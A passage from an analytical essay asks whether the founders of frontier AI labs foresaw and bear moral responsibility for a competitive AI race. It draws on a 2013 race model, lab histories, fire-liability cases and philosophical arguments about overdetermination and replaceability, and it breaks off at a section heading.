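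Anthropic may once have meant to stay behind the frontier. A commenter on *Anthropic's Core Views on AI Safety*, a forum discussion of the 2023 document, reported hearing from an employee that the company wanted to be near the front, so that its research stayed relevant, but not at the front, where it would speed up the race. A later forum post, *What could be more topical on the EAF than the theory of change and ethics of Anthropic PBC?*, reportedly argues that Anthropic's leaders repeatedly gave early investors and staff this impression, and then released models that the company itself described as advancing the frontier.

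This evidence is secondhand and does not prove that anybody made a promise. But if Anthropic did plan to stay behind and later moved ahead, its founders might have been right to start a cautious follower and wrong to turn it into a leader. The benefits they expected from staying behind would not automatically justify moving ahead, because leading involves more of the acceleration that staying behind was meant to avoid.

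### xAI and Safe Superintelligence

Musk left OpenAI's board in 2018 and launched xAI in July 2023. Hagy (2023), in *Elon Musk and his archrival Sam Altman are racing to create a superintelligent A.I.*, described Musk and Altman as agreeing that AI could wipe out humanity and racing each other for that reason. OpenAI had been founded on the same plan, with Google as the rival.

Three years later, Musk gave a less heroic account in a July 2026 interview with *The Economist*, available as the transcript *Elon Musk on AI* (2026). He said that for a long time he had declined to take part in AI, or had created OpenAI as a counterweight to Google, which then had "more or less a monopoly". He said Anthropic had come out of OpenAI and was now the leader, and that these steps had "knock-on effects that accelerated AI, which wasn't really my intention". Since every path seemed to lead to acceleration,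 he said, he could either be sad about it or "join the club".

Founders rarely admit this, and Musk's admission covers his own decision as well as Altman's. But it is weak evidence of how much OpenAI sped up AI development. Musk gave no figures, and he had been fighting OpenAI in court until two months earlier. The remark also suits him, because it implies that starting xAI did no extra harm if AI would have accelerated whatever he chose.

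In the "join the club" exchange, Musk did not claim that xAI makes the outcome safer, so the remark is not a prevention argument. He said in the same interview that he could not stop AI even if he wanted to. But a man who joins a gang because he cannot break it up has still joined it, so the analogy with duress counts heavily against xAI if it pleads competitive pressure.

Sutskever left OpenAI in 2024 and co-founded Safe Superintelligence. The company named no rival in its launch announcement, but it was plainly responding to the way other labs worked. It would have a single product, safe superintelligence, and a business model that protected its research from short-term commercial pressure. It also planned to advance capabilities as fast as possible while keeping safety ahead. Its founders had seen commercial pressure at OpenAI and tried to design a lab without it. They would therefore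 find it harder to plead a survival excuse in the future, because they knew about the pressure and said they had dealt with it.

### Where one lab changed another's plans

The best evidence that labs sped up the race would be a case of one lab acting sooner because of another, and the clearest example is ChatGPT. Daily Sabah reports that in early 2022 Anthropic trained the first version of its chatbot Claude and held it back for safety research. OpenAI had similar projects, and at one point its officials considered launching a chat assistant in March 2023 with its next large model, GPT-4. In mid-November 2022, Altman heard rumors of Anthropic's project and told staff to get a chatbot ready as fast as possible. OpenAI released ChatGPT two weeks later, on 30 November. The account relies on unnamed sources, but four people described Altman's order.

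According to Reuters, OpenAI already had the technology and was thinking of releasing an assistant in March, so the rumor brought the launch forward by about four months. These facts support a smaller claim than Reuters's suggestion that the AI boom might not have spread so quickly without this rivalry. Anthropic's founders contributed to the rush by building a competitor, but they had released nothing and were deliberately holding their product back. Altman made the decision to launch, and it would be harsh to blame them as much as him for his reaction.

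The episode also shows a weakness in a careful lab's plan to build powerful models and delay their release. Holding back a model protects the public from that model, but rivals can still hear about it and speed up their own work.

Later examples from the same report are more about the companies' direction than their speed. In late 2024 Amodei moved researchers to reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering, after seeing OpenAI's early success with them. After Anthropic's coding tool became popular in late 2025, OpenAI put more resources into its own. On 1 June 2026 Anthropic announced that it had filed confidentially to sell shares to the public, and OpenAI followed a week later. Altman reportedly clashed with his finance chief over whether OpenAI could be ready in time. These events don't prove that either company's models improved faster, but stock market investors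 will add to the pressure that both companies already cite.

The early emails show that OpenAI's founding also affected researchers' pay. In December 2015 Altman heard that DeepMind was about to make "massive counteroffers" to OpenAI's recruits, and he asked Musk whether he could raise everyone's pay by $100,000 to $200,000. OpenAI raised the founding team's salaries by $100,000 the day after the launch. But pay in the field was already high. Brockman's notes from two months later list one Facebook researcher's pay as $800,000 a year, mostly in stock.

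The second effect is on research. OpenAI's founders wanted someone other than Google to develop advanced AI first, but their lab gave Google a useful tool. Sutskever told Musk in July 2017 that Google's DeepMind had directly used an OpenAI algorithm in its work on teaching simulated bodies to run and jump. Six months later Andrej Karpathy, an OpenAI founder who had moved to Tesla, warned that a lab which could not compete with Google but published its research might be "making things worse" by helping Google for free. OpenAI had chosen openness partly for its own benefit, since in January 2016 Sutskever had defended sharing everything, at least in the short term, as a way to recruit.

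### The scaling of GPT

Anthropic's harshest critics start with what its founders did before they left OpenAI. Amodei co-led the team that built the language models GPT-2 and GPT-3. In January 2020 he and several future co-founders published a paper on "scaling laws", which describe how a model's performance improves with more data, computing power and parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it). GPT-3 came out later that year and had ten times as many parameters as any earlier model of its type.

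The journalist Karen Hao reports in her book on OpenAI that Amodei wanted to train GPT-3 on all ten thousand chips of a new Microsoft supercomputer, at a time when a few dozen counted as a lot. Some colleagues preferred to scale up gradually. Amodei argued that OpenAI should scale as fast as possible but delay releasing the result, and use its lead to make the model safe. The critics reply that publishing the method gave away much of that lead, and that researchers who wanted slower progress should not have published a way to speed it up.

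Hao's account of what happened next supports part of this criticism. After OpenAI offered outsiders access to GPT-3 in June 2020, DeepMind put more resources into large language models. Jeff Dean, then head of Google Research, urged his division to pool its computing power and train one giant model. But Google's leaders did not act on his proposal until ChatGPT alarmed them more than two years later, and Meta's leaders also held back. GPT-3 therefore changed some rivals' plans, but it mainly affected what their researchers wanted to do. ChatGPT had a much larger effect on executives and their budgets.

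The critics also guess that OpenAI's existence brought a product like ChatGPT forward by at least a few years. That may be right, since Google had invented the underlying design but had not built such a product. But nobody can observe what would have happened without OpenAI, and the labs can answer that others would have scaled up soon anyway. A fair judgment of blame must also consider Amodei's reason for going fast, which was to gain time for safety.

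People remain responsible for prior fault when they change employers. If the scaling of GPT-3 at OpenAI was reckless, the Anthropic founders responsible for it could not blame the resulting race on others when they started their new company. This does not apply to Anthropic staff who had nothing to do with GPT-3.

### Could there have been one cooperative project?

Some critics say that before 2015 the world might have built advanced AI in a single cooperative project, and that OpenAI's founding ended that hope. One reader of *OpenAI Email Archives from Musk v. Altman* makes the milder claim that Musk dramatically intensified a race in which DeepMind had no real competition, and that clearer communication between him and Page might have prevented this.

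The emails offer limited support for the claim that the founders destroyed a real chance of a single project. The founders considered a neutral research group, a nonprofit and a merger with Tesla, but no published message shows them seriously discussing joining DeepMind or negotiating safety terms with Google. They seem to have given up on that option early, if they ever considered it. But DeepMind belonged to a large company with its own commercial interests, and Facebook already had a well-paid research group. A single project would have needed those companies to cooperate, and probably foreign governments as well. The claim is conjecture, though it is reasonable to criticize the founders for not trying harder to cooperate.

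OpenAI planned for cooperation in one respect. In a draft announcement of March 2019, it said it was willing to merge with an organization that shared its values, even if its investors got nothing, to avoid a race that would make safety hard to prioritize. When its board fired Altman in November 2023, directors spoke briefly with Amodei about merging the two labs under him, then moved on to other ideas. The news infuriated many employees. It is easy to write a merger clause when no suitable partner exists, but much harder to honor it after years of rivalry.

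In the *Financial Times* column *Can AI's leaders really put aside rivalry for the common good?*, Murgia (2026) argues that the split between OpenAI and Anthropic led to a "race-like dynamic" toward ever more powerful models. The ChatGPT story fits this account well, but the split cannot be the whole explanation. OpenAI was racing Google before Anthropic existed, and in the summer of 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI all released new models within a month, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Musk says frontier AI models should face peer review from rival labs*.

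The labs have also cooperated to some extent. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic have at times tested the safety of each other's models before release, and that both signed voluntary safety commitments. A careless developer would have been less likely to agree to either. If Amodei is right, benefits like these outweigh the extra speed, and a complete account of the labs' contribution has to count them as well as the harm.

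All five labs chose to enter the field, which weakens the survival version of the excuse for each of them. Whether a lab added to the danger matters for the prevention version, and the evidence that it did is much stronger for OpenAI and Anthropic's founders than for xAI or Safe Superintelligence. The table lists only effects described in emails or reporting, and leaves out estimates of how much each lab shortened the timetable.

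| Lab | Rival cited | Expected benefit | Documented contribution to competition |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepMind (2010) | None | General-purpose AI | Its success moved OpenAI's founders to compete; Altman heard that it planned large counteroffers to their recruits |
| OpenAI (2015) | Google and DeepMind, in private emails at the time and in public later | AI that no single company controls | Raised pay to keep researchers; published an algorithm that DeepMind used; scaled up GPT-3; rushed out ChatGPT |
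| Anthropic (2021) | None in its 2023 account; others describe a break with Altman's OpenAI | Lower total risk, by setting an example that others follow | Rumors of its chatbot hastened ChatGPT; its coding tool led OpenAI to invest more in its own; its founders had earlier scaled up GPT-3 |
| xAI (2023) | OpenAI, in press coverage at the time | Protecting humanity from dangerous AI; by 2026, Musk spoke only of joining in | Added another frontier developer |
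| Safe Superintelligence (2024) | None by name | Safety research free from commercial pressure | Added another developer that aims at superintelligence |

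## Could the founders have foreseen the race?

Founders who helped cause a race are blameworthy only if they foresaw it or carelessly failed to, and lacked a good enough reason to go ahead. Warnings about competition to build AI are older than any of the five labs, but they became much more specific between DeepMind's founding in 2010 and OpenAI's in 2015.

### What DeepMind's founders could see

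In 1993 the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge argued that automation brings such a competitive advantage that a law against it would only ensure someone else got it first. His argument explains why nobody would stop, but it isn't a prediction that developers would neglect safety to win.

Shane Legg, who co-founded DeepMind in 2010, came closer in a talk he gave in London on Halloween 2009. According to *Halloween nightmare scenario, early 2020's* (Wood, 2009), Legg expected many research groups to be building brain-like general AI by the early 2020s. He expected some to get promising results and be allowed to use the largest supercomputers, while nobody had a practical theory of how to make the results safe. This was a good forecast, and it contains most of the conditions for a dangerous race, but at least in Wood's summary, it lacks the idea that the groups would hurry because of one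 another.

*2009 Shane Legg funding safe AGI* quotes an August 2009 blog post in which Legg compared a single, centrally coordinated project to betting on one horse. He preferred a parent organization that would back several teams, drop the ones that made no progress, and concentrate on safety once a team began to succeed. His co-founder Demis Hassabis imagined something more like the Manhattan Project, with the best scientists working together in seclusion, according to a *Book review* of *The Infinity Machine*, Sebastian Mallaby's history of DeepMind. Under both plans, one organization could have slowed the work when it became dangerous, but neither plan seems to have allowed for a rich rival outside it.

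That was natural to overlook in 2010. The same review reports that the investor Peter Thiel backed DeepMind partly because general AI was a contrarian bet, and that by late 2012 he thought it had become too mainstream and too expensive. Critics therefore have a stronger case against DeepMind's sale to Google in early 2014 than against its founding. By then, Musk had just tried to buy the company himself, and a detailed warning about AI races had been public for several months.

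### The 2013 model

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman warned of an AI race in 2013 in *Racing to the Precipice*, a report by Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. It models teams that compete to build the first powerful AI and can go faster by taking fewer precautions.

In the model, each of *n* teams has a random capability *c* between 0 and a maximum *μ*, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). The team with the highest score, *c* − *s*, builds its AI first. That AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*, whatever precautions the other teams took.

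A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. If a rival succeeds, the team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between teams. At *e* = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at *e* = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. The maximum *μ* measures how much skill matters compared with skimping on safety. When *μ* is large, a team gains little by skimping.

In the simplest case, nobody knows how capable any team is, including their own. Armstrong and colleagues thought this was close to reality in 2013, because researchers knew what resources they had but not how hard AI would be. Suppose two teams, with *e* and *μ* both equal to 1, start with safety at 0.8. If one team cuts its safety by 0.01, its chance of winning rises by about 0.01. A win is worth 0.8, so it gains about 0.008. But it would have won half the time anyway, and in those cases it now runs an extra 0.01 risk of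 disaster, an expected loss of 0.005. The team is therefore better off cutting safety, and the other team can make the same calculation.

The teams stop at 0.5, where the gain and the loss are both 0.005. This is a Nash equilibrium, meaning neither team can do better by changing its choice alone. The chance of disaster is now 50 percent. If both teams had kept total safety, each would still have won half the time with no disaster, so the race has made both worse off.

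The general formula for this case is *s* = *μ*/(*en*), or total safety if *μ* is at least as large as *en*. More teams or more enmity therefore mean less safety. The formulas for all three levels of information give these chances of disaster when *μ* = 1:

| Teams and enmity | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, *e* = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
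| 5 teams, *e* = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 teams, *e* = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 teams, *e* = 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

Halving the enmity between two ignorant teams eliminates the danger, so the report recommends building trust, agreeing on common aims and merging projects.

Surprisingly, information increases the danger. A team that knows it is weak has a reason to take risks with safety. When all teams know each other's capabilities, the leader is only as safe as its lead allows. At full enmity, a leader that is ahead by 0.3 chooses a safety level of 0.3, and so runs a 70 percent risk of disaster. Extra teams usually increase the danger too, except when skill matters a lot and each team knows only its own capability. In that case only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against many others.

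A team with no rivals would choose total safety. So in the simplest case at full enmity, a second team raises the risk from zero to 50 percent, while a fifth raises it only from 75 to 80. If DeepMind had no serious competitor in 2015, then in the model OpenAI's entry did the most harm, and later founders did less, even though they had more warning.

### What the model leaves out

The model has a fixed number of teams, so none of them decides whether to enter. All the teams have the same attitudes, so the model cannot represent the lab Amodei describes, whose safety methods others copy. It also has no regulator, and no team can pause, because each chooses its level of safety only once.

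*Superintelligence 28*, published by an online reading group in March 2015, includes comments by the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage. He thought the model was probably too simple to fit reality well, because safety and capability might support each other and customers might reward ethical companies. But he also wrote that arms races are everywhere in the global economy and that AI was already in one.

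Models published in 2026 suggest that a careless race is less certain than the 2013 model implies. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, two firms choose their speed at every moment and may stop. Faster progress on safety and a greater hazard both make it easier for them to slow down together, although racing can remain an equilibrium even when safety work advances almost as fast as AI. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* analyzes a game in which players are either always safe or always unsafe. Both players end up unsafe if unsafe play carries less than about a 52 percent risk of losing everything, and both end up safe if the risk is above 92 percent. Between those levels, either outcome is possible.

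The finding about information may not hold up either. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) cites work in which hidden capabilities make it harder for firms to keep to a slower pace. The founders had none of this research, but it suggests that a sensible reader in 2015 could have taken the 2013 model as a good reason to worry about incentives without knowing whether a careless race would happen.

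### What OpenAI's founders had read and said

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, who co-wrote the 2013 model, repeated its main warning in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). As *Superintelligence 28* summarizes the passage, several projects close to success might all sacrifice safety for a better chance of winning. Bostrom recommended collaboration, starting early, while nobody knew who stood to gain most from it.

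Sam Altman praised the book in *Machine intelligence, part 1*, a blog post in which he called superhuman machine intelligence probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. In *Machine intelligence, part 2*, he asked governments to regulate it, ideally in a way that would "slow down the bad guys and speed up the good guys". He responded to the worry that regulation would let another country develop the technology first by saying that a little regulation was unlikely to overcome the "huge head start" of American companies. Dataconomy's *Y Combinator's Sam Altman Jumps on AI Regulation Bandwagon* (2015) dates the second post to the first week of March 2015, nine months before OpenAI's launch.

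Altman thanked several people, "especially Dario" Amodei, for reading drafts of both posts. So Amodei knew these arguments nearly six years before he co-founded Anthropic, though he may not have agreed with them.

Altman's recommending the book does not prove that he had absorbed its few pages on races. A commenter on *OpenAI email archives* says that Altman and Musk had both read it and both met Bostrom in 2015, but gives no proof. Altman's emails to Musk are better evidence. In May 2015 he proposed that someone other than Google should build AI first, which makes sense only if he expected a contest to be first. In June he wrote that safety should be "a first-class requirement". He clearly foresaw competition and meant to be careful, but the emails are much less clear about whether he foresaw that competition might make his own lab less careful.

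Musk had another warning. The *Book review* quotes Mallaby as saying that Musk attended a meeting of DeepMind's safety board at SpaceX and heard DeepMind's plans before he helped start a rival. Hassabis saw this as a double-cross. This account is his side of the story, but if it is right, Musk knew that DeepMind's leaders hoped to avoid a race by keeping the best people together, and that a new lab would make that harder.

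### Criticism after the launch

OpenAI's founders announced the lab on 11 December 2015, and critics responded within days. *What will it take to build virtuous AI* (2015) quoted Patrick Lin, a philosopher who studies AI ethics, who doubted that removing the profit motive would remove the danger. Two days later the blogger Scott Alexander published *Should AI Be Open?* (2015), which describes a race between Dr. Good, who tests his AI for as long as it takes, and Dr. Amoral, who wants to finish first. Dr. Amoral has the advantage because testing takes time. If Dr. Good also publishes his research, as OpenAI planned to, Dr. Amoral can download it and skip the testing. On 26 December, *Will OpenAI inadvertently create the problem it is trying to solve* (2015) compared the plan to publishing the design of a nuclear bomb so that good people would have more bombs than bad ones.

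Hassabis sent Alexander's essay to Musk on 2 January 2016. In an email published in Internal Tech Emails' *Steve Jobs and hiring* (2026), he warned that OpenAI's approach was "actually very dangerous" and might increase the risk to the world. Ilya Sutskever summarized the argument accurately for Musk and replied that OpenAI would share less as AI came closer. Musk answered "Yup". Hassabis had an obvious interest in discouraging a competitor, but he was right about at least one thing, since OpenAI's founders later gave up most of their openness.

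Sutskever's reply addressed openness but not competition, which Alexander had also raised. Alexander had heard that several teams were already rushing ahead, competing so intensely that people would abandon every other value to avoid being overtaken. Hoffman later made the point more directly in *OpenAI makes humanity less safe*, arguing that a credible close competitor made DeepMind more dangerous than it would have been alone, however dangerous that might have been.

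These warnings came too late to count against the decision to found OpenAI, but they do count against what its leaders did next, because the lab was then only a few weeks old and could still have changed course.

By 2018 the warning was close to official. The Asilomar principles, which came out of a January 2017 conference of AI researchers, stated that developers should cooperate to avoid cutting corners on safety. In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018) argued that both an AI race and even talk of one could be harmful. They saw signs of a real race in the competition for researchers and in China's national ambitions.

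OpenAI's Charter, from the same year, contains the clearest statement of the danger by any lab. OpenAI worried about late-stage development "becoming a competitive race without time for adequate safety precautions". It promised that if a careful project that shared its values came close to building AGI first, it would stop competing and help. It would settle the details case by case, but a typical trigger might be a better-than-even chance that the other project would succeed within two years. Nobody who led OpenAI after that could say the danger had not occurred to them, and that includes Amodei, who was there when the company trained GPT-3.

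### Three standards of foresight

Three legal standards give different results for each lab. The Model Penal Code's is the hardest for a critic to meet, because it requires that a founder knowingly ran the risk of a race that would probably push his lab into dangerous work. Under a fair version of *Hasan*, a critic must show only that a reasonable founder would have foreseen that kind of race. On a literal reading of *Hasan*, foresight of any competitive pressure would be enough. The table covers only foresight, not whether the founders had a good reason to go ahead.

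| Lab | New warnings since the previous founding | Knew that a dangerous race was probable | Should have foreseen a dangerous race | Should have foreseen some pressure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepMind (2010) | Vinge's essay; Legg's own talk | Not shown | Doubtful | Yes |
| OpenAI (2015) | Armstrong and colleagues; Bostrom's book | Arguable | Yes | Yes |
| Anthropic (2021) | Critics of OpenAI; Asilomar; Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh; the Charter | Probably | Yes | Yes |
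| xAI (2023) | The rush after ChatGPT | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Safe Superintelligence (2024) | A further year of that rush | Yes, but its founders planned to avoid the pressure | Yes | Yes |

The last column is the same for every lab, so it is useless for telling one founder from another.

DeepMind's result in the middle column is debatable. Legg had predicted that many groups would be working on AI without a theory of safety, and a critic could say this made a race easy to foresee. But a reasonable person in 2010 might easily have failed to foresee that billionaires would fund a rival out of fear of DeepMind itself.

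OpenAI's founders had much less excuse for failing to foresee the race. They started the lab because they expected a contest, and a book that Altman had publicly recommended explained how such a contest could damage safety. It is uncertain how probable they thought this was. Altman believed that superhuman AI was probably still decades away, which would have left plenty of time for governments or the labs to prevent a careless race.

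Anthropic's founders had worked under OpenAI's Charter and had seen rivalry with Google increase OpenAI's need for money. Musk had even more warning. In March 2023 he signed an open letter describing AI labs as caught in an out-of-control race, and he launched xAI four months later.

### Hindsight

People who know how something turned out tend to overestimate how predictable it was. In a 1975 experiment, the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff asked people to read about an obscure nineteenth-century war and judge how likely each possible outcome had been. Those he told that a particular outcome had happened rated it as more likely than the other participants did. Anyone who judges the founders today has the same problem, because they already know that the race happened.

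Relying on dated documents only partly solves the problem, because a critic will naturally collect the warnings that came true. Alexander foresaw that careless developers would set the pace, but he was mainly afraid that careless strangers would download a powerful AI that OpenAI had given away. The race that followed was instead between a few companies with huge budgets that kept most of their best work secret.

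Informed people also disagreed at the time. Hibbard (2016), in *A Defense of Humans for Transparency in Artificial Intelligence*, replied to Alexander that only a few institutions would have enough computing power to build human-level AI first. This was a reasonable defense of openness, and the costs of training today's models support it. But Hibbard also wrote of "the race to human-level AI" as something that would obviously happen, as Brundage had a year earlier. People on different sides of the argument took a race for granted, so hindsight can't be the only reason it now looks foreseeable.

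The objection succeeds for DeepMind, because the case against its founders depends on linking remarks that look connected only in hindsight. For OpenAI, it makes the first standard harder to meet, since we should be slow to assume that Altman thought a careless race was probable. It does little to help the founders of xAI or Safe Superintelligence, who could already see the race.

Hindsight can also make a lab's early judgment look better than it was. If other companies have copied Anthropic's safety policies, its founders' hopes now look better grounded than they may have been in 2021.

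### Was the risk justified?

The labs' best answer is that their founders had good grounds to expect their own labs to lower the overall risk. A founder who had such grounds would have no prior fault, even if he had read every warning in the record.

To justify entering the race, a careful founder would have to believe that competition won't make his own lab too dangerous. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a careless company working alone has a 40 percent chance of causing a disaster. If the founder enters, he has an even chance of finishing first, but the careless company hurries and its risk rises to 50 percent. If his own lab can keep its risk at 10 percent, the overall risk falls to 30 percent, and he should enter. But if competition pushes his lab's risk up to 40 percent, the overall risk rises to 45 percent, and he should have stayed out.

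So the justification depends on two forecasts, one about how careless the rival would have been alone and the other about how careful the founder's own lab will remain. The 2013 model gives a reason to doubt the second. Every team in it would be perfectly safe without rivals, but the teams cut their precautions when they compete. A founder who had read it needed a reason to think his lab would be different.

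OpenAI's founders had some basis for their forecast about their own lab, because they set it up as a nonprofit with no shareholders to satisfy. But before the launch, Musk was already arguing that it had to raise enough money to look serious beside Google. Their forecast about Google had even less support. They had little evidence that Hassabis would be careless or tyrannical, and in the emails they never tried to estimate whether a second lab would make him more or less careful.

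Even Alexander allowed that the founders might be right. If Dr. Good was already losing, he wrote, OpenAI might be a desperate attempt to get ahead and make room for some safety research. The Charter later offered a similar justification, that OpenAI had to be on the cutting edge because "policy and safety advocacy alone would be insufficient". That is plausible, since outsiders can't test models they don't have. But, like Amodei's argument about raising standards, it is a better reason to be near the frontier than to lead.

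Anthropic's founders were better placed to make both forecasts. They had worked at OpenAI and seen how it made decisions about safety, so they had direct evidence about at least one rival. They had also seen a lab with a nonprofit board and an explicit promise about races come under commercial pressure, which should have made them cautious about predicting their own restraint. On this evidence, their decision to enter is easier to defend than OpenAI's, particularly if they meant to stay slightly behind the frontier.

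If a founder honestly believed, on poor grounds, that his lab would lower the risk, negligence seems a fairer charge than recklessness. He should have examined his reasons more carefully, but he did not knowingly take an unjustified risk. This may best describe OpenAI's founders in 2015. If so, they would usually keep a duress-like excuse under the Model Penal Code but lose it under *Hasan*.

A lab's justification for entering the race can also depend on promises about what it will do later. OpenAI's case for working at the cutting edge came with a promise to stop competing if a careful rival was about to succeed, and *Planning for AGI and beyond* still cited that promise as one of the ways the company had aligned its incentives with a good outcome. The principles OpenAI published in 2026 leave the promise out, according to Index.vn's *OpenAI updates guiding principles with three key changes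 since the 2018 version*. The company's leaders can't use the old promise to justify the risks they take now, though the omission doesn't make the decisions of 2018 any worse if they meant what they wrote.

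## Does one lab's entry matter if the race would have happened anyway?

A founder who foresaw the race can still reply that other people were already trying to build powerful AI and would have raced each other whether or not he joined. If so, his company did not create the predicament it now uses as an excuse.

But every other founder can say the same. If five labs are racing and any four would have raced without the fifth, no single lab made the difference, and it seems that nobody is responsible for a race that the five labs plainly created. Such a race is overdetermined, meaning it has several causes and would have occurred even if any one of them had been absent. American judges faced the same problem in cases about fires.

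### Two fires

Sparks from a locomotive in Wisconsin started a fire northeast of a landowner's property. A second fire, whose origin nobody could prove, approached from the northwest. The fires joined 940 feet from the property and then destroyed it, as either fire would have done alone.

The usual test of causation is whether the harm would have happened but for the defendant's act. The railroad caused nothing under that test, because the other fire would have burned the property anyway. Whoever set the other fire could make the same argument. Justice Owen (1927) rejected this result in *Kingston v. Chicago & N. W. Ry. Co* and held the railroad responsible for the whole loss. He reasoned that if each wrongdoer could plead the other's wrong, both would escape liability and the innocent victim would bear the loss. Owen also quoted a legal writer's comparison with two gunmen who each fatally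 wound the same person. The writer thought it "childish casuistry" to debate which of them was innocent because the other was guilty.

Owen would have allowed two exceptions. A railroad might escape liability if its fire had joined one started by lightning or been swallowed up by a raging forest fire, but the railroad would have to prove this. Here the fires were roughly equal in size, and he was morally certain that a person had started the second.

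Minnesota's supreme court had been stricter in 1920. A locomotive had started a fire in a bog during a drought, and larger fires from the west may have overtaken it before it reached the plaintiff's land. The trial judge told the jury that the railroad was liable if its fire was a substantial factor in the damage. The supreme court approved the instruction and was unwilling to excuse the railroad merely because a fire that was nobody's fault would have done the same damage.

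A third test comes from legal theory. *What We Together Do* (Parfit 1988) quotes the legal philosophers H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré, who thought that the but-for test fails in these cases unless we also consider which conditions were sufficient. In its developed form, the third test counts an act as a cause if it was a necessary element of a set of conditions sufficient for the outcome. The locomotive fire, the wind and the dry ground were together enough to burn the property, and the wind and the dry ground would not have been enough without that fire. So the locomotive fire was a cause, and by the same reasoning so was the other fire.

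Suppose that any two AI labs are enough to make a race, and that five enter at about the same time. None of them caused the race under the but-for test, but all of them did under the sufficient-set test, because each lab together with one other would have been enough, while the other alone would not. The substantial-factor test depends on a lab's size, but it does not specify how big a factor has to be. OpenAI might have seemed a minor factor beside Google in 2015, but that was no longer plausible by the time it released ChatGPT.

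The real labs entered over a span of fourteen years, and when a lab entered affects what it could have caused. The race was already running when Musk launched xAI, so under any of the tests, xAI did not cause it to begin. It could only have made the race faster, closer or harder to stop.

Owen's first exception was for fires that nobody set, such as those started by lightning. A founder might invoke it by comparing scientific progress to lightning, but a race consists of people's decisions. It is less clear how Owen would have treated a fire that a careful person started by accident. His rule applied to two negligent parties, so its wording doesn't cover a reckless lab whose rivals are blameless.

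His reasoning does not extend to blame. When a fire destroys someone's property, somebody has to bear the loss, and it is better that a wrongdoer should, but there is no fixed amount of blame that we have to share out. *Kingston* is good authority that a lab can be a cause of an overdetermined race, but it does not settle how much the lab's founders are to blame.

### Rivals who choose to speed up

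Two fires merge without anyone deciding that they should, whereas a new lab speeds up a rival only if the rival's leaders decide to respond. English criminal law often treats a decision like that as breaking the causal link. *Novus Actus and Beyond* (2021), an article on causation in the criminal courts, discusses a House of Lords case about a drug user who injected himself and died. The judges held that his supplier had not caused his death, because he was an informed adult who had made his own choice.

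The article criticizes this principle, partly because judges apply it inconsistently. For example, an attacker can remain responsible for injuries caused by the victim's own attempt to escape. The difference may be that an attacker forces the victim to react, whereas the supplier put no pressure on the drug user.

If a lab's rivals acted freely when they sped up in response to its entry, then the lab also acts freely when it speeds up in response to them, and its survival excuse fails. If competition leaves labs little choice, the lab's entry put its rivals under the same kind of pressure, so their reactions don't break the causal link between its entry and their acceleration. The lab's best reply is that the pressure was unequal. A small lab may hardly worry Google, while Google's budget threatens the small lab's existence. That reply is fair for a new entrant but weakens as the lab catches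 up.

### "If I don't do it, someone else will"

Moral philosophers have debated the same problem without considering liability. In *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It*, Jonathan Glover (1975) separated the argument "if I don't do it, someone else will" from other arguments that a single act is insignificant.

One of those other arguments is that each person's share of the harm is too small to matter. Glover answered it with a story about bandits, which Pomona College's class notes, *Ethical Theory Spring 2021* (2021), list among the paper's key points. A hundred bandits raid a village and each steals one villager's lunch, a bowl of a hundred baked beans. The next week, each bandit instead takes one bean from every bowl. No villager could notice the loss of one bean, but a hundred villagers still go hungry. Under Glover's "principle of divisibility," each bandit is responsible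 for a hundredth of the total harm, which is one lunch, the same as in the first raid.

Frontier labs are few and large, so the argument that each contributes only a small share of the harm is of little use to them. They need the argument that another lab would have taken their place, and the example of the bandits and the beans does not refute it. If another bandit had been waiting to take any bean the first one left, the villagers would have lost the same amount whatever the first bandit did.

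Venkatesh (2023), in *Inefficacy, Pre-emption and Structural Injustice*, calls these cases of pre-emption. His main example is Bernard Williams's story of George, a scientist who opposes chemical weapons and is offered a job developing them. If George refuses, another scientist will do the same work, so his decision changes nothing about the weapons, even though the work itself matters a great deal. Venkatesh thinks such cases are very common in markets, where a firm that treats its workers better may simply lose business to one that treats them worse.

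A popular answer to the worry that an act makes no difference is to look at its average effect. Kagan (2011), in *Do I Make a Difference?*, imagines a butcher who orders another crate of 25 chickens whenever he has sold 25. Most customers have no effect on his orders, but one in 25 causes the slaughter of 25 more chickens, so buying a chicken kills one chicken on average. But the argument works only because customers don't know where they are in the count. Kagan imagines a light at the counter that stays green until the next sale will trigger an order. A customer who sees green knows that buying a chicken will make no difference.

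George sees a green light because he is certain that someone will replace him, but a founder rarely has that certainty. In *The inefficacy objection to consequentialism*, Budolfson (2018) disputes arguments like Kagan's, and Venkatesh notes that people can often be fairly sure they are nowhere near a threshold. But it is hard to see how anyone could have been sure of this in 2015, when few organizations were in the field and each watched the others closely.

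Replacement is also usually partial. In Venkatesh's example, someone who emits a tonne less carbon may leave some fuel for others to burn, so total emissions fall, but by less than a tonne. Similarly, a founder who hires ten researchers away from Google adds less to the race than one who brings ten new people into the field, and new investors add more than those who would otherwise have backed a competitor.

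Julia Nefsky, a philosopher who has written several replies to Kagan, doubts that every case contains a hidden trigger. In one of her examples, ten thousand people each pour a pint of water into a cart for ten thousand thirsty men. Each pint gives each man one extra drop, too little for him to feel. *Apparent Vagueness and Graded Harms* (2013) defends Kagan's side by arguing that either many contributions make very small differences or a few trigger large ones. In *The Problem of Collective Impact*, Nefsky (2016) argues that an act can help bring about an outcome without making a difference to it, but only if its part in causing the outcome is not superfluous.

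This condition matters more for AI labs than the dispute about drops of water. Nefsky argues in *Fairness, Participation and the Real Problem of Collective Harm* that group membership alone doesn't explain why an act is wrong if the act could play no significant part in the harm. So a critic who blames a lab should point to something the lab did that affected the race, not just to its membership in the group that made the race.

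### Parfit's change of mind

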